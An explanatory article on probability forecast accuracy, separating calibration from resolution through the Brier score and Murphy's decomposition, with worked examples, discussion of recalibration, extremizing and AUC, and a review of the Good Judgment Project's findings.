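# Calibration and resolution: the two parts of forecast accuracy

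## What calibration and resolution measure, and how one formula separates them

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls before the summer. A single outcome rarely proves such a forecast right or wrong, because events with a 30% chance should sometimes happen. Meteorologists, psychologists and statisticians therefore judge a forecaster on many questions together, looking at both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she puts at 70% happen. Resolution is how well her forecasts tell cases apart, measured by how far the observed frequencies for her different stated probabilities spread around the base rate, which is the share of all the questions on which the event happened.

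A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no resolution. Suppose forecaster A said 30% on each of 100 yes/no questions, and the event happened on 30 of them. A's calibration is perfect, but the forecasts didn't help anyone tell which 30 events to expect. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the base rate is always a calibrated forecast, but that most people would not find it very informative. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, says this forecast "does not discriminate at all". Discrimination is the general ability to tell events that happen from events that do not, and resolution is one way of measuring it.

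### One score for accuracy

The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

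Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed. Statisticians call his score a proper scoring rule because forecasters expect the best score when they state their true beliefs. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q but states p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. If she believes 70%, she expects 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100% to look decisive.

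Brier added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones given here. His example has ten forecasts and rain on three occasions, the same 30% base rate as the 100 questions above. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21 (0.42 on his scale), the same as A's score. The forecasts in his table scored 0.095 (0.19 on his scale).

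Two other forecasters, B and C, answer the same 100 questions as A. B is cautious and forecasts only 10% or 50%, while C is bolder and forecasts 5% or 90%.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| B | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| C | 5% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| C | 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

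The Brier scores are 0.21 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.1875 for C, so B has the best score. But the last column shows that C separated the questions more widely than B did, into a group where the event happened 10% of the time and a group where it happened 60% of the time. C then assigned the wrong probabilities to these groups, most obviously by saying 90% where 60% would have been right. A single score can't show whether a forecaster sorted the questions badly or sorted them well but gave the groups the wrong probabilities.

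### Murphy's three terms

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the formula that does this in 1973:

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

To compute the terms, sort the N questions by the probability that the forecaster stated. For each distinct probability pₖ, let nₖ be the number of questions that got it and fₖ the share of those on which the event happened. Let b be the base rate. Then, adding up over all the distinct probabilities:

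REL = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − fₖ)²

RES = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − b)²

UNC = b × (1 − b)

REL, the reliability term, measures calibration error. It compares the forecast probability with the observed frequency in each group of forecasts, and larger groups count for more. The name is confusing because a higher REL means worse calibration. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better label. A and B both have a REL of 0. C's REL is 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.60)² = 0.0375, nearly all of it from the 90% forecasts.

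RES, the resolution term, compares the observed frequency in each group with the base rate. The formula subtracts it, so a higher RES improves the score. A has only one group, whose frequency is the base rate, so its RES is 0. B's groups lie 0.2 below and 0.2 above the base rate, for a RES of 0.04. C's groups lie 0.2 below and 0.3 above, for a RES of 0.06. The stated probabilities pₖ affect RES only by determining which questions are grouped together. RES can never exceed UNC, and equals it when the event either always or never happens within each group.

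UNC, the uncertainty term, is the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate, as A does. It depends on the questions, not the forecaster. It peaks at 0.25 when the event happens half the time and shrinks towards 0 as the event becomes very rare or very common. With a base rate of 30%, it is 0.21.

| Forecaster | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
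| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.0375 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.1875 |

The sum is exact as long as all the forecasts in each group have the same value. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, shows that this condition matters when analysts group neighbouring probabilities.

UNC can be hard to beat, even though A reached it with no insight into any particular question. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, asked 38 students and faculty members at two Michigan universities for probabilities on 20 college basketball games. The home team won 65% of them, which makes UNC 0.2275. Only nine of the 38 people scored better than that, and fifteen did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because nobody could know the 65% in advance. Yates notes that setting a constant forecast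 near the base rate takes background knowledge; a banker has a fair idea of how often personal loans default, and most other people do not. A constant forecast of c scores UNC plus (c − b)², so a forecaster who said 50% to all 100 questions in the running example would score 0.25, which is UNC plus 0.04 of calibration error.

### Where the terms come from

Murphy's original proof was long. It involved solving quadratic equations repeatedly, along with some geometry. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter route, which also makes the terms easier to understand. He scores three sets of forecasts on the same questions:

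- the forecasts as issued
- the recalibrated forecasts, in which the frequency fₖ replaces each stated probability pₖ
- the constant base rate

Call their Brier scores S(issued), S(recalibrated) and S(constant). Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives an identity that is true whatever the numbers are:

S(issued) = [S(issued) − S(recalibrated)] − [S(constant) − S(recalibrated)] + S(constant)

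Siegert's result is that the two brackets and the final term are REL, RES and UNC. The proof needs one piece of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out compactly. Within a group where the event happens with frequency f, a forecaster who states p averages a score of

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

Someone who states f instead of p scores f(1 − f) in that group. The issued forecast p therefore scores (p − f)² more than the recalibrated forecast f, and the average of this difference across groups, weighted by size, is REL. Someone who states the base rate b scores (b − f)² + f(1 − f), which is (b − f)² more than the recalibrated forecast, and the weighted average of that difference is RES. If all the questions are treated as one group with frequency b and forecast b, the score is b(1 − b), which is UNC.

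C's forecasts score 0.1875 as issued, 0.15 after recalibration, and 0.21 if each is replaced by the base rate. Miscalibration therefore adds 0.0375 to C's score, and resolution makes the recalibrated score 0.06 lower than the base rate's. Recalibration leaves B's score at 0.17, so C does worse than B as issued but better after recalibration. The recalibration is fitted to the same outcomes used to score it, so these scores don't measure how well it would work on new questions.

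Siegert also tried the method on real forecasts. He used a climate model's output for the 27 years from 1983 to 2009, taking each year's probability that the coming European summer would be warmer than the previous one. These forecasts scored 0.139 as issued and 0.116 after recalibration in five groups, while a constant forecast of the base rate scored 0.241. So REL was about 0.02 and RES about 0.125. The model was informative about which summers would be warmer, and miscalibration worsened its score only slightly. With so few forecasts, the figures are only an illustration, and Siegert presents them as one.

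### What Murphy changed

Murphy was refining an idea from Sanders (1963), a meteorologist who studied forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sanders described probability forecasting as sorting occasions into categories of likelihood and then labelling each category with a probability. He showed that the Brier score is the sum of two terms, one for each task. The labelling term is the same as REL. The sorting term is the average of fₖ(1 − fₖ) over the groups, and it is small when the event happens almost always or almost never within each group.

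Sanders's sorting measure equals the score after recalibration: 0.17 for B and 0.15 for C. Confusingly, Sanders also called it "resolution", although lower is better in his version. But the measure mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster with no ability to sort gets 0.21 when the base rate is 30% and 0.09 when it is 10%.

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided Sanders's sorting measure into UNC minus RES, and claimed only "certain advantages" for the new partition. Yates explains that outside forces determine UNC, while the forecaster controls RES. The change doesn't affect how forecasters rank on a fixed set of questions, because RES is largest exactly when Sanders's measure is smallest, but it helps in comparing forecasters who faced different questions.

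Comparing raw Brier scores across different sets of questions can mislead, because the scores also depend on how often the event occurs. In a hypothetical case from Yates, one diagnostician scores 0.13 and another scores 0.23, where lower is better. The disease affects 10% of the first diagnostician's patients and 45% of the second's, so UNC is 0.09 for the first group and 0.2475 for the second. The first diagnostician therefore did 0.04 worse than a constant forecast of the base rate would have done, while the second did 0.0175 better.

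### The terms on a calibration plot

A graph that meteorologists call a reliability diagram shows both REL and RES. Stated probability runs along the bottom and observed frequency runs up the side, with one point for each distinct probability the forecaster used. The graph also has two reference lines, a diagonal where stated probability equals observed frequency and a horizontal line at the base rate.

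REL is the points' average squared vertical distance from the diagonal, and RES is the same measure from the horizontal line, both weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. A has a single point, where the two lines cross. B's two points are on the diagonal, at 10% and 50%. C's first point is slightly above the diagonal (5% stated, 10% observed) and its second is well below it (90% stated, 60% observed). But C's points are, on average, further from the horizontal line than B's.

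Brier published a table of this kind in 1950, from 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecasters gave it a chance below 20%, and half the time when they gave it 80% or more. The points rise from left to right, so the forecasts carried information, but they rise much less steeply than the diagonal. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, which amounts to recalibration. He added that readers also need to know how often the forecaster used each probability. On any such plot, a point far from the diagonal might represent only a few forecasts or a large number of them.

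### Resolution has no direction

Because RES squares the distance from the base rate, it is the same whether forecasts point toward the truth or away from it. For example, a forecaster might give 0% to each of the 30 events that happen and 100% to the 70 that do not. The event happens every time in the 0% group and never in the 100% group, so RES is 0.21, the maximum, equal to UNC. REL and the Brier score are both 1, the worst possible value. On the plot, the two points sit in the top left and bottom right corners. Recalibration would make these forecasts perfect by changing each 0% to 100% and each 100% to 0%.

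Yates makes the same point with the example of a market analyst. Suppose that share prices always rise when the analyst gives them a 20% chance of rising, and never rise when the analyst says 70%. An investor who noticed the pattern could make a fortune. Yates argues that resolution is the more fundamental skill, since calibration concerns only the choice of numerical labels. He points out that one could compute RES even if the forecaster's categories were not numbers.

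That seems right for RES, which measures how much someone can learn from the categories if they already know what each has meant in the past. But a client who hears a forecast of 70% for the first time, and has to act on it without a track record, would be better off with A than with the backwards analyst. Such complete reversals are rare in practice, and Merkle and Hartman say that in most cases a good RES value does mean higher probabilities for the things that happen. But nobody can confirm this from RES alone, so it should never be quoted without REL or the overall score.

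### Other scores

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a common proper scoring rule. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Bröcker proved that the same three-part split exists for every strictly proper score, for questions with any finite number of possible answers. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her honest probability. DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar result for yes/no events in 1982, though Bröcker notes that few atmospheric scientists seemed to know of it.

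In each case, the uncertainty term is the expected score of the base rate, the resolution term is the improvement from the base rate to the recalibrated forecast, and the reliability term is what the forecaster loses by not being calibrated. The split therefore doesn't depend on squaring. According to Siegert, the Brier score is special because these differences become squared distances on the calibration plot.

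The sizes of the terms depend on the score. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), A gets 0.611, B gets 0.509 and C gets 0.601. The order is unchanged, but C's calibration error now cancels about 93% of the benefit of its resolution, compared with 62.5% under the Brier score, because sixteen of the events that C put at 90% did not happen.

Later work extends the idea beyond probabilities. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, treats a lack of systematic mistakes and high information content as the two basic properties of accurate forecasts of every type, including plain numerical predictions. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, rewrite the split for such predictions so that one term is the distance between a prediction and its calibrated version, and the other is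 the distance between that version and a constant.

Comparing forecasts with a constant is a choice. Siegert argues that the comparison should be with whatever forecast people would use if the forecaster were unavailable, and that the base rate is often too easy to beat. He scored the climate model's forecasts of the summer temperature itself, in degrees, first against the long-run average and then against a simple prediction from the previous year's temperature. The resolution term fell from 0.079 to 0.043, even though the model's forecasts were the same in both calculations.

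## When calibration and resolution trade off, and how their measurement misleads

In the running example, C sorted the questions better than B but gave the groups worse labels. Merkle and Hartman point out that if two forecasters have the same average Brier score, neither can be better on both calibration and resolution, which follows from simple algebra. They also come close to stating a general law when they write that "better calibration is related to worse discrimination and vice versa". That broader claim is about how forecasters behave, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

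### What the algebra allows

UNC is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so subtracting one forecaster's formula from another's removes it:

Score₁ − Score₂ = (REL₁ − REL₂) − (RES₁ − RES₂)

If two forecasters' scores are equal, REL − RES must be equal too. The forecaster whose RES is 0.02 higher must therefore also have a REL that is 0.02 higher, which means worse calibration.

When scores are unequal, one forecaster can do better than another on both calibration and resolution. Someone who says 50% to all 100 questions has a REL of 0.04 and a RES of 0. Despite being badly overconfident at 90%, C does better on both, with 0.0375 and 0.06. So the equal-score result doesn't limit what a forecaster can achieve. But it can mislead anyone who studies a group with similar scores, such as the leaders of a tournament, because REL and RES will tend to rise and fall together within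 that group even if good forecasters in general are good at both.

Merkle and Hartman's own data may be a case of this. They compared four forecasting systems that gave daily probabilities on 76 questions in a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each question had two to five possible answers, and the figures are on Brier's 0 to 2 scale. UNC was 0.769 for all four systems.

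| System | RES (higher is better) | REL (lower is better) | Brier score | UNC − RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.198 | 0.353 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.149 | 0.320 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.138 | 0.333 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.136 | 0.349 | 0.216 |

The systems rank in exactly opposite order on RES and REL. System 1 had the best discrimination but the worst score, and System 4 had the best calibration but the second-worst score. The trade-off between the two varied a great deal. System 2 had 0.010 less RES than System 1 but 0.049 less calibration error, so its score was much better. System 4 had 0.020 less RES than System 3 and only 0.002 less calibration error, so its score was worse.

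Four systems are too few to establish a general tendency, especially since their scores differ less than their RES or REL values do. The 90% interval for the difference in REL between Systems 2 and 3 runs from −0.009 to 0.038, so it isn't clear that their calibration differed.

System 1 may have sorted the questions well but kept its probabilities too close together. Yates's version of the split measures discrimination by the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which also depends on how far apart the stated probabilities are. System 1 came last on that measure, but the last column of the table shows that it would have had the best score of the four with no calibration error.

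### What recalibration can repair

Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, describe reliability and resolution as independent attributes. They write that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. This is because recalibration changes the probability assigned to each group of forecasts, but not which forecasts are in the group.

Recalibration can lower RES if it merges probabilities that had different observed frequencies. If a correction turned both B's 10% and B's 50% into 30%, B's forecasts would be the same as A's. Forecasting services do a milder version of this when they publish probabilities in a few broad categories. Stephenson and colleagues studied 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea surface temperatures and found that sorting the probabilities into a few categories made their Brier score of 0.19 up to 25% worse.

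It is harder to know what the new labels should be. C said 90% on 40 questions, and the event happened on 24 of them. With so few outcomes, the 95% margin of error around the observed 60% is about 15 percentage points, so the right label could be from 45% to 75%. Pohle's *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* points out that recalibration requires exact knowledge of a forecaster's systematic mistakes, that very few forecasters track them, and that structural change can make old records a poor guide. A forecaster who hears that she is overconfident may also become more careful, and a correction based on her old habits would then overshoot.

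*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) finds that the terms computed from a sample overstate how much recalibration could improve the score. For Siegert's 27 summer forecasts, the improvement depended on the recalibration method. Recalibrating in five groups lowered the score from 0.139 to 0.116, but a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, which is less able to fit chance patterns in the data, lowered it only to 0.128. When Siegert fitted the same curve by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, the score was 0.138, barely below the original.

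Some calibration habits carry over to new subjects. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave AI models experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. They trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. Its calibration transferred to the new field, but its discrimination did not. The model had learned how to use the probability scale but lacked the knowledge to rank hypotheses in an unfamiliar field.

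### Hedging and extremizing

A forecaster who gives the base rate on every question is as uninformative as A. Even C, who is poorly calibrated, would do worse this way, with a score of 0.21 instead of 0.1875.

Suppose C instead moves every forecast only 40% of the way towards the base rate of 30%, so that 5% becomes 15% and 90% becomes 66%. The groups are the same as before, so RES stays at 0.06. REL falls from 0.0375 to about 0.003, and the score improves to 0.153. Hedging by a fixed rule doesn't reduce resolution as long as different forecasts stay different.

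Hedging case by case can worsen discrimination, though. Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from a prior probability of 50%, which matched the share of hypotheses in their test that were true. Calibration improved modestly, but discrimination got worse. A formula would have preserved the order of the forecasts, whereas the instruction changed both their order and their spread.

Extremizing goes the other way, moving probabilities closer to 0 or 1. A common rule replaces p with

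pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. This adds no information, and RES stays the same. It helps only if the original forecasts were too timid.

Averages of several people's forecasts are often too close to 50%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron and colleagues (2014) attribute this partly to the probability scale stopping at 0% and 100%. Someone whose evidence supports 95% can err upwards by at most 5 points but downwards by far more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Taking the median avoids this problem.

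The other explanation applies to medians too. Each forecaster allows for what she doesn't know, but the group knows more than she does. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two advisers hold separate pieces of evidence, each of which alone justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who saw both pieces would multiply the two odds of 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, or 84%. If the advisers had read the same newspaper article instead, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse. The correct amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which is usually unknown. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, raises the related worry that the choice of *a* gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom.

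Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that it should move an average away from the prior probability, which matters for rare events. Suppose the prior is 10% and two advisers with separate evidence both say 30%. Each has found something that makes the event more likely, and their combined evidence supports about 62%. The usual rule with a = 2 moves the forecast away from 50% instead, lowering it to 16%.

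*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, shows that extremizing belongs to a broader family of adjustments called Platt scaling. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to forecasts by the language model GPT-5.1, which worsened the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They also had a second model read the first model's forecasts and reasoning on several related questions, which improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when the reasoning was left out.

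### New information and sharpness

New information raises resolution. Suppose B learns something that splits the 50 questions forecast at 50% into halves, with the event happening 20% of the time in one and 80% in the other. If B states those frequencies, RES rises from 0.04 to 0.085, REL stays at 0, and the score improves from 0.17 to 0.125. Pohle proves more generally that a forecast containing all the information in another forecast, and more, has at least as much resolution.

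A real trade-off arises when a forecaster takes noisy information at face value because she doesn't know how far to trust it. In Pohle's example, she forecasts a number that is the sum of a signal and pure luck, each with a variance of 1. A constant forecast has an average squared error of 2. If she sees the signal plus noise with variance v, and reports what she sees, her error is 1 + v. When v is 0.5, her resolution is 0.67, her calibration error is 0.17, and her total error is 1.5. When v is 2, her resolution is still 0.33, but her calibration error is 1.33 and her total error is 3, which is worse than the constant forecast. If she knew how noisy the information was, she could report a third of what she sees and cut her error to 1.67.

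Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed the influential rule that forecasters should be chosen by maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts. For yes/no questions, it can be measured as the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the base rate, which is 0 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.18 for C. B's sharpness equals its RES, as it must for any calibrated forecaster. C's sharpness is three times its RES because its forecasts were further from the base rate than the outcomes justified.

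Gneiting and colleagues showed why calibration checks are not enough by simulating four forecasters on 10,000 occasions. One knew everything that anyone could know in advance, and another always issued the same long-run distribution. All four essentially passed a popular check of whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecast distributions. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) similarly points out that calibration curves cannot reveal information loss. A's single point would lie on the diagonal whether A knew nothing or had thrown away excellent evidence.

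The weakness of the sharpness rule is that it requires perfect calibration, which hardly anyone achieves. Read strictly, it would rank A above C because C fails this condition, even though C has the better Brier score. Pohle instead proposes minimizing calibration error and maximizing resolution together, which amounts to minimizing the overall score.

### The number of groups

Some apparent trade-offs come from how analysts compute the terms. If a forecaster types random probabilities with six decimal places, she almost never repeats a number, so each group contains one question and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. RES then equals UNC, its maximum, although she knows nothing, and REL equals her entire Brier score.

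The same thing happens to a lesser extent whenever groups are small. Neither the score nor UNC depends on the grouping, so if an analyst splits a group of identical forecasts, REL and RES must rise by the same amount. A forecaster who uses many different probabilities can therefore seem to have better resolution and worse calibration than one who uses only a few round ones. When Merkle and Hartman rounded System 2's forecasts to the nearest 10 percentage points instead of the nearest 5, both terms fell by about 0.02. Each system made 8,968 daily forecasts, but on only 76 questions, so this effect could account for part of the opposite rankings in their table.

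Using very few groups creates the reverse problem, because a single group always has a RES of 0.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard calculation overestimates REL and underestimates UNC, while RES can err in either direction. No unbiased version exists, but theirs has smaller biases. It subtracts the following amount from both REL and RES, adding up over groups with at least two forecasts:

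(1/N) × Σ nₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

It then adds b(1 − b)/(N − 1) to RES and UNC. For C, the correction lowers REL from 0.0375 to 0.0341 and RES from 0.06 to 0.0587. For B, it gives a REL of −0.0035. The true REL cannot be negative, so this means there is no sign of miscalibration in the data.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction in 100 simulations with 250 forecasts each. The forecasts took only six values, so the groups were fairly large. The standard RES was still about 11% too high on average, and the corrected one was about 1% too low.

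### AUC

AUC measures discrimination without grouping the forecasts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. The running example has 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one event that happened and one that did not. B gave the event that happened the higher probability in 1,125 pairs and gave both events the same probability in 850, for an AUC of (1,125 + 425)/2,100 = 0.738. C has 1,296 correctly ordered pairs and 708 ties, for an AUC of 0.786. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUC is 0.5.

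Unlike RES, AUC depends on whether the event happens more often when the forecast is higher, so perfectly backwards forecasts get an AUC of 0. Recalibration leaves C's AUC at 0.786, because 10% and 60% are in the same order as 5% and 90%. No adjustment that preserves the order of the forecasts changes AUC.

That also means AUC does not measure calibration. C would get an AUC of 0.786 by forecasting 1% and 2%. In Igoe and colleagues' test, the AI models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. Platt scaling corrected most of the miscalibration without changing AUC, but Igoe and colleagues needed the correct answers to fit it.

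### Question wording and mixed topics

Forecasting tournaments often include unrelated questions, and the choice between asking whether a government will fall and whether it will survive can be arbitrary. Negating a question turns a 30% forecast into a 70% one and reverses the outcome. The Brier score stays the same, but the base rate and RES can change.

Suppose someone rewords 50 of A's 100 questions to ask whether the event will not happen, including 15 of the 30 on which it did. A now says 30% on 50 questions, where the answer is yes 15 times, and 70% on the other 50, where the answer is yes 35 times. The base rate rises from 30% to 50%. A knows no more than before and still scores 0.21, but RES rises from 0 to 0.04, UNC from 0.21 to 0.25, and AUC from 0.5 to 0.7.

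One partial solution is to word every question so that "yes" means the status quo will change, but this doesn't suit all questions. Merkle and Hartman instead randomly reshuffle the answer labels many times and average the results. With yes/no questions, this pushes the base rate towards 50%, which they acknowledge is artificial.

Mixing topics can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where forecasters know each island's climate but can't otherwise predict the weather. Suppose that 90% of days are warm on one island and 10% on the other, and forecasters give those probabilities every day. On each island, RES is 0 and AUC is 0.5. If an analyst pools equal numbers of days from both, the base rate becomes 50%, RES becomes 0.16 and AUC becomes 0.90. In Hamill and Juras' simulations, the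 apparent skill grew as the climates moved further apart. They warn that pooling also hides real differences between forecasters, since even a mediocre forecast looks nearly perfect when the islands are very different.

Their remedy is to score each group of questions against its own base rate. This is clearly right for weather stations with long records, but less obviously right for a tournament about world politics, where part of a forecaster's skill is knowing that coups are rare and that incumbents often win. Scoring against one overall base rate credits that knowledge, while scoring against each topic's base rate credits only the ability to tell cases apart within a topic. Scoring by topic also requires someone to assign each question to a topic, and many political questions fit several.

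## What the Good Judgment Project found about each

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

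Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described the project in *Superforecasting* (2015). According to the chapter notes in Scattered Thoughts' *Why are some experts good at making predictions* (2016), the book explains the two qualities with a weather forecaster who always states the seasonal average (forecaster A in the running example). She will be well calibrated over time, but less useful than an equally well calibrated forecaster who also looks at current conditions. The notes define resolution as how extreme the probabilities are, but that is sharpness. A Long Now Foundation summary of a talk by Tetlock wrongly credits a meteorologist with high resolution because it rained on 7 of the 10 days she put at 70%. A single group of forecasts can't show resolution.

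The book's appendix, reprinted by Good Judgment as *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, says that long-term accuracy requires good scores on both calibration and resolution. This is true of excellent accuracy, because a Brier score can approach 0 only if REL is close to 0 and RES is close to UNC.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 outcomes. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions. Participants got no training, a 45-minute module on probability, or a similar module on imagining alternative scenarios. They worked alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. The probability module taught them to start from how often similar events had happened,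 average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

In the second year the researchers kept only the probability module, and people worked either alone or in teams. The researchers also put the 60 best performers from the first year, who became the first superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12.

The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are on the 0 to 1 scale, so each is half the published figure.

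| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training improved both calibration and resolution in both years. Teams improved resolution in both years, but Mellers and colleagues report a calibration gain from teams only for the second. The evidence is much stronger for resolution than for calibration. The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the spread within them. For resolution, it was 78.5 and 60.9 in the two years for group work, and 18.5 and 16.2 for training. For calibration, the values for training were only 3.2 and 3.8, just enough for statistical significance.

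Superforecasters beat trained regular teams on calibration (t = 11.03) and on resolution (t = 4.12). The researchers credit much of the superforecasters' accuracy to resolution. The larger t value for calibration doesn't contradict this, because a t value shows how clearly two groups differ, not how much the difference contributes to the Brier score. The article charts average resolution scores but gives no matching averages for calibration, so readers can't divide up the gap. The researchers are probably right, because calibration was good in general, which left little room to improve it. If every forecast by the trained teams had been 10 percentage points off, their REL would have been 0.01, and superforecasters led them by 0.045 in the middle two weeks.

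The small-group problem from the previous section may also have distorted the t values. The researchers appear to have scored each person separately, using bins about 2.5 percentage points wide. Members of regular teams answered 61 questions on average, and superforecasters answered 95. The problem therefore probably inflated REL and RES more for regular team members, which would exaggerate the superforecasters' lead in calibration and hide part of their lead in resolution.

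Forecasts of 100% were the worst calibrated. When people declared an outcome certain in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating.

Careful updating can still worsen a forecaster's score on a single question. One question in 2011 asked whether a clash with government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as time passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72, about the same as a constant forecast of 15% and worse than the 0.655 scored by untrained individuals.

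It is less clear what made superforecasters so good, because nobody assigned people to that group at random. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams, but they were already well ahead in the first week. They also didn't fall back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had only been lucky. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The project repeated the exercise with later groups, but Scattered Thoughts objects that those groups also went into elite teams, so the repetition can't separate the forecasters' own ability from the effect of the teams.

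### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) analyzed the same data in *Bias, Information, Noise*, but divided accuracy into three different components. Bias is a systematic tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is what the forecaster knows that bears on the outcome. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

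They illustrate this with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The base rate is 25%. Consider three forecasters, each of whom hears the result of one of the two flips:

- The first has no bias or noise. She says 0% after tails and 50% after heads.
- The second wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so she says 0% or 60%.
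- The third also hears the result of an unrelated flip and thinks that both results count. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

When the third forecaster says 100%, two heads come up half the time. When she says 0%, they come up one time in six. Murphy's formula gives these results:

| Forecaster | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias or noise | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
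| Biased | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.13 |
| Noisy | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

Bias damages only calibration here, but noise damages both calibration and resolution. Two-thirds of the damage from noise is in REL and one-third is in RES. Recalibration would change the noisy forecaster's 100% forecasts to 50% and her 0% forecasts to 17%, improving her score to 0.167. It could not improve her score to 0.125, because her forecasts no longer show which flip mattered.

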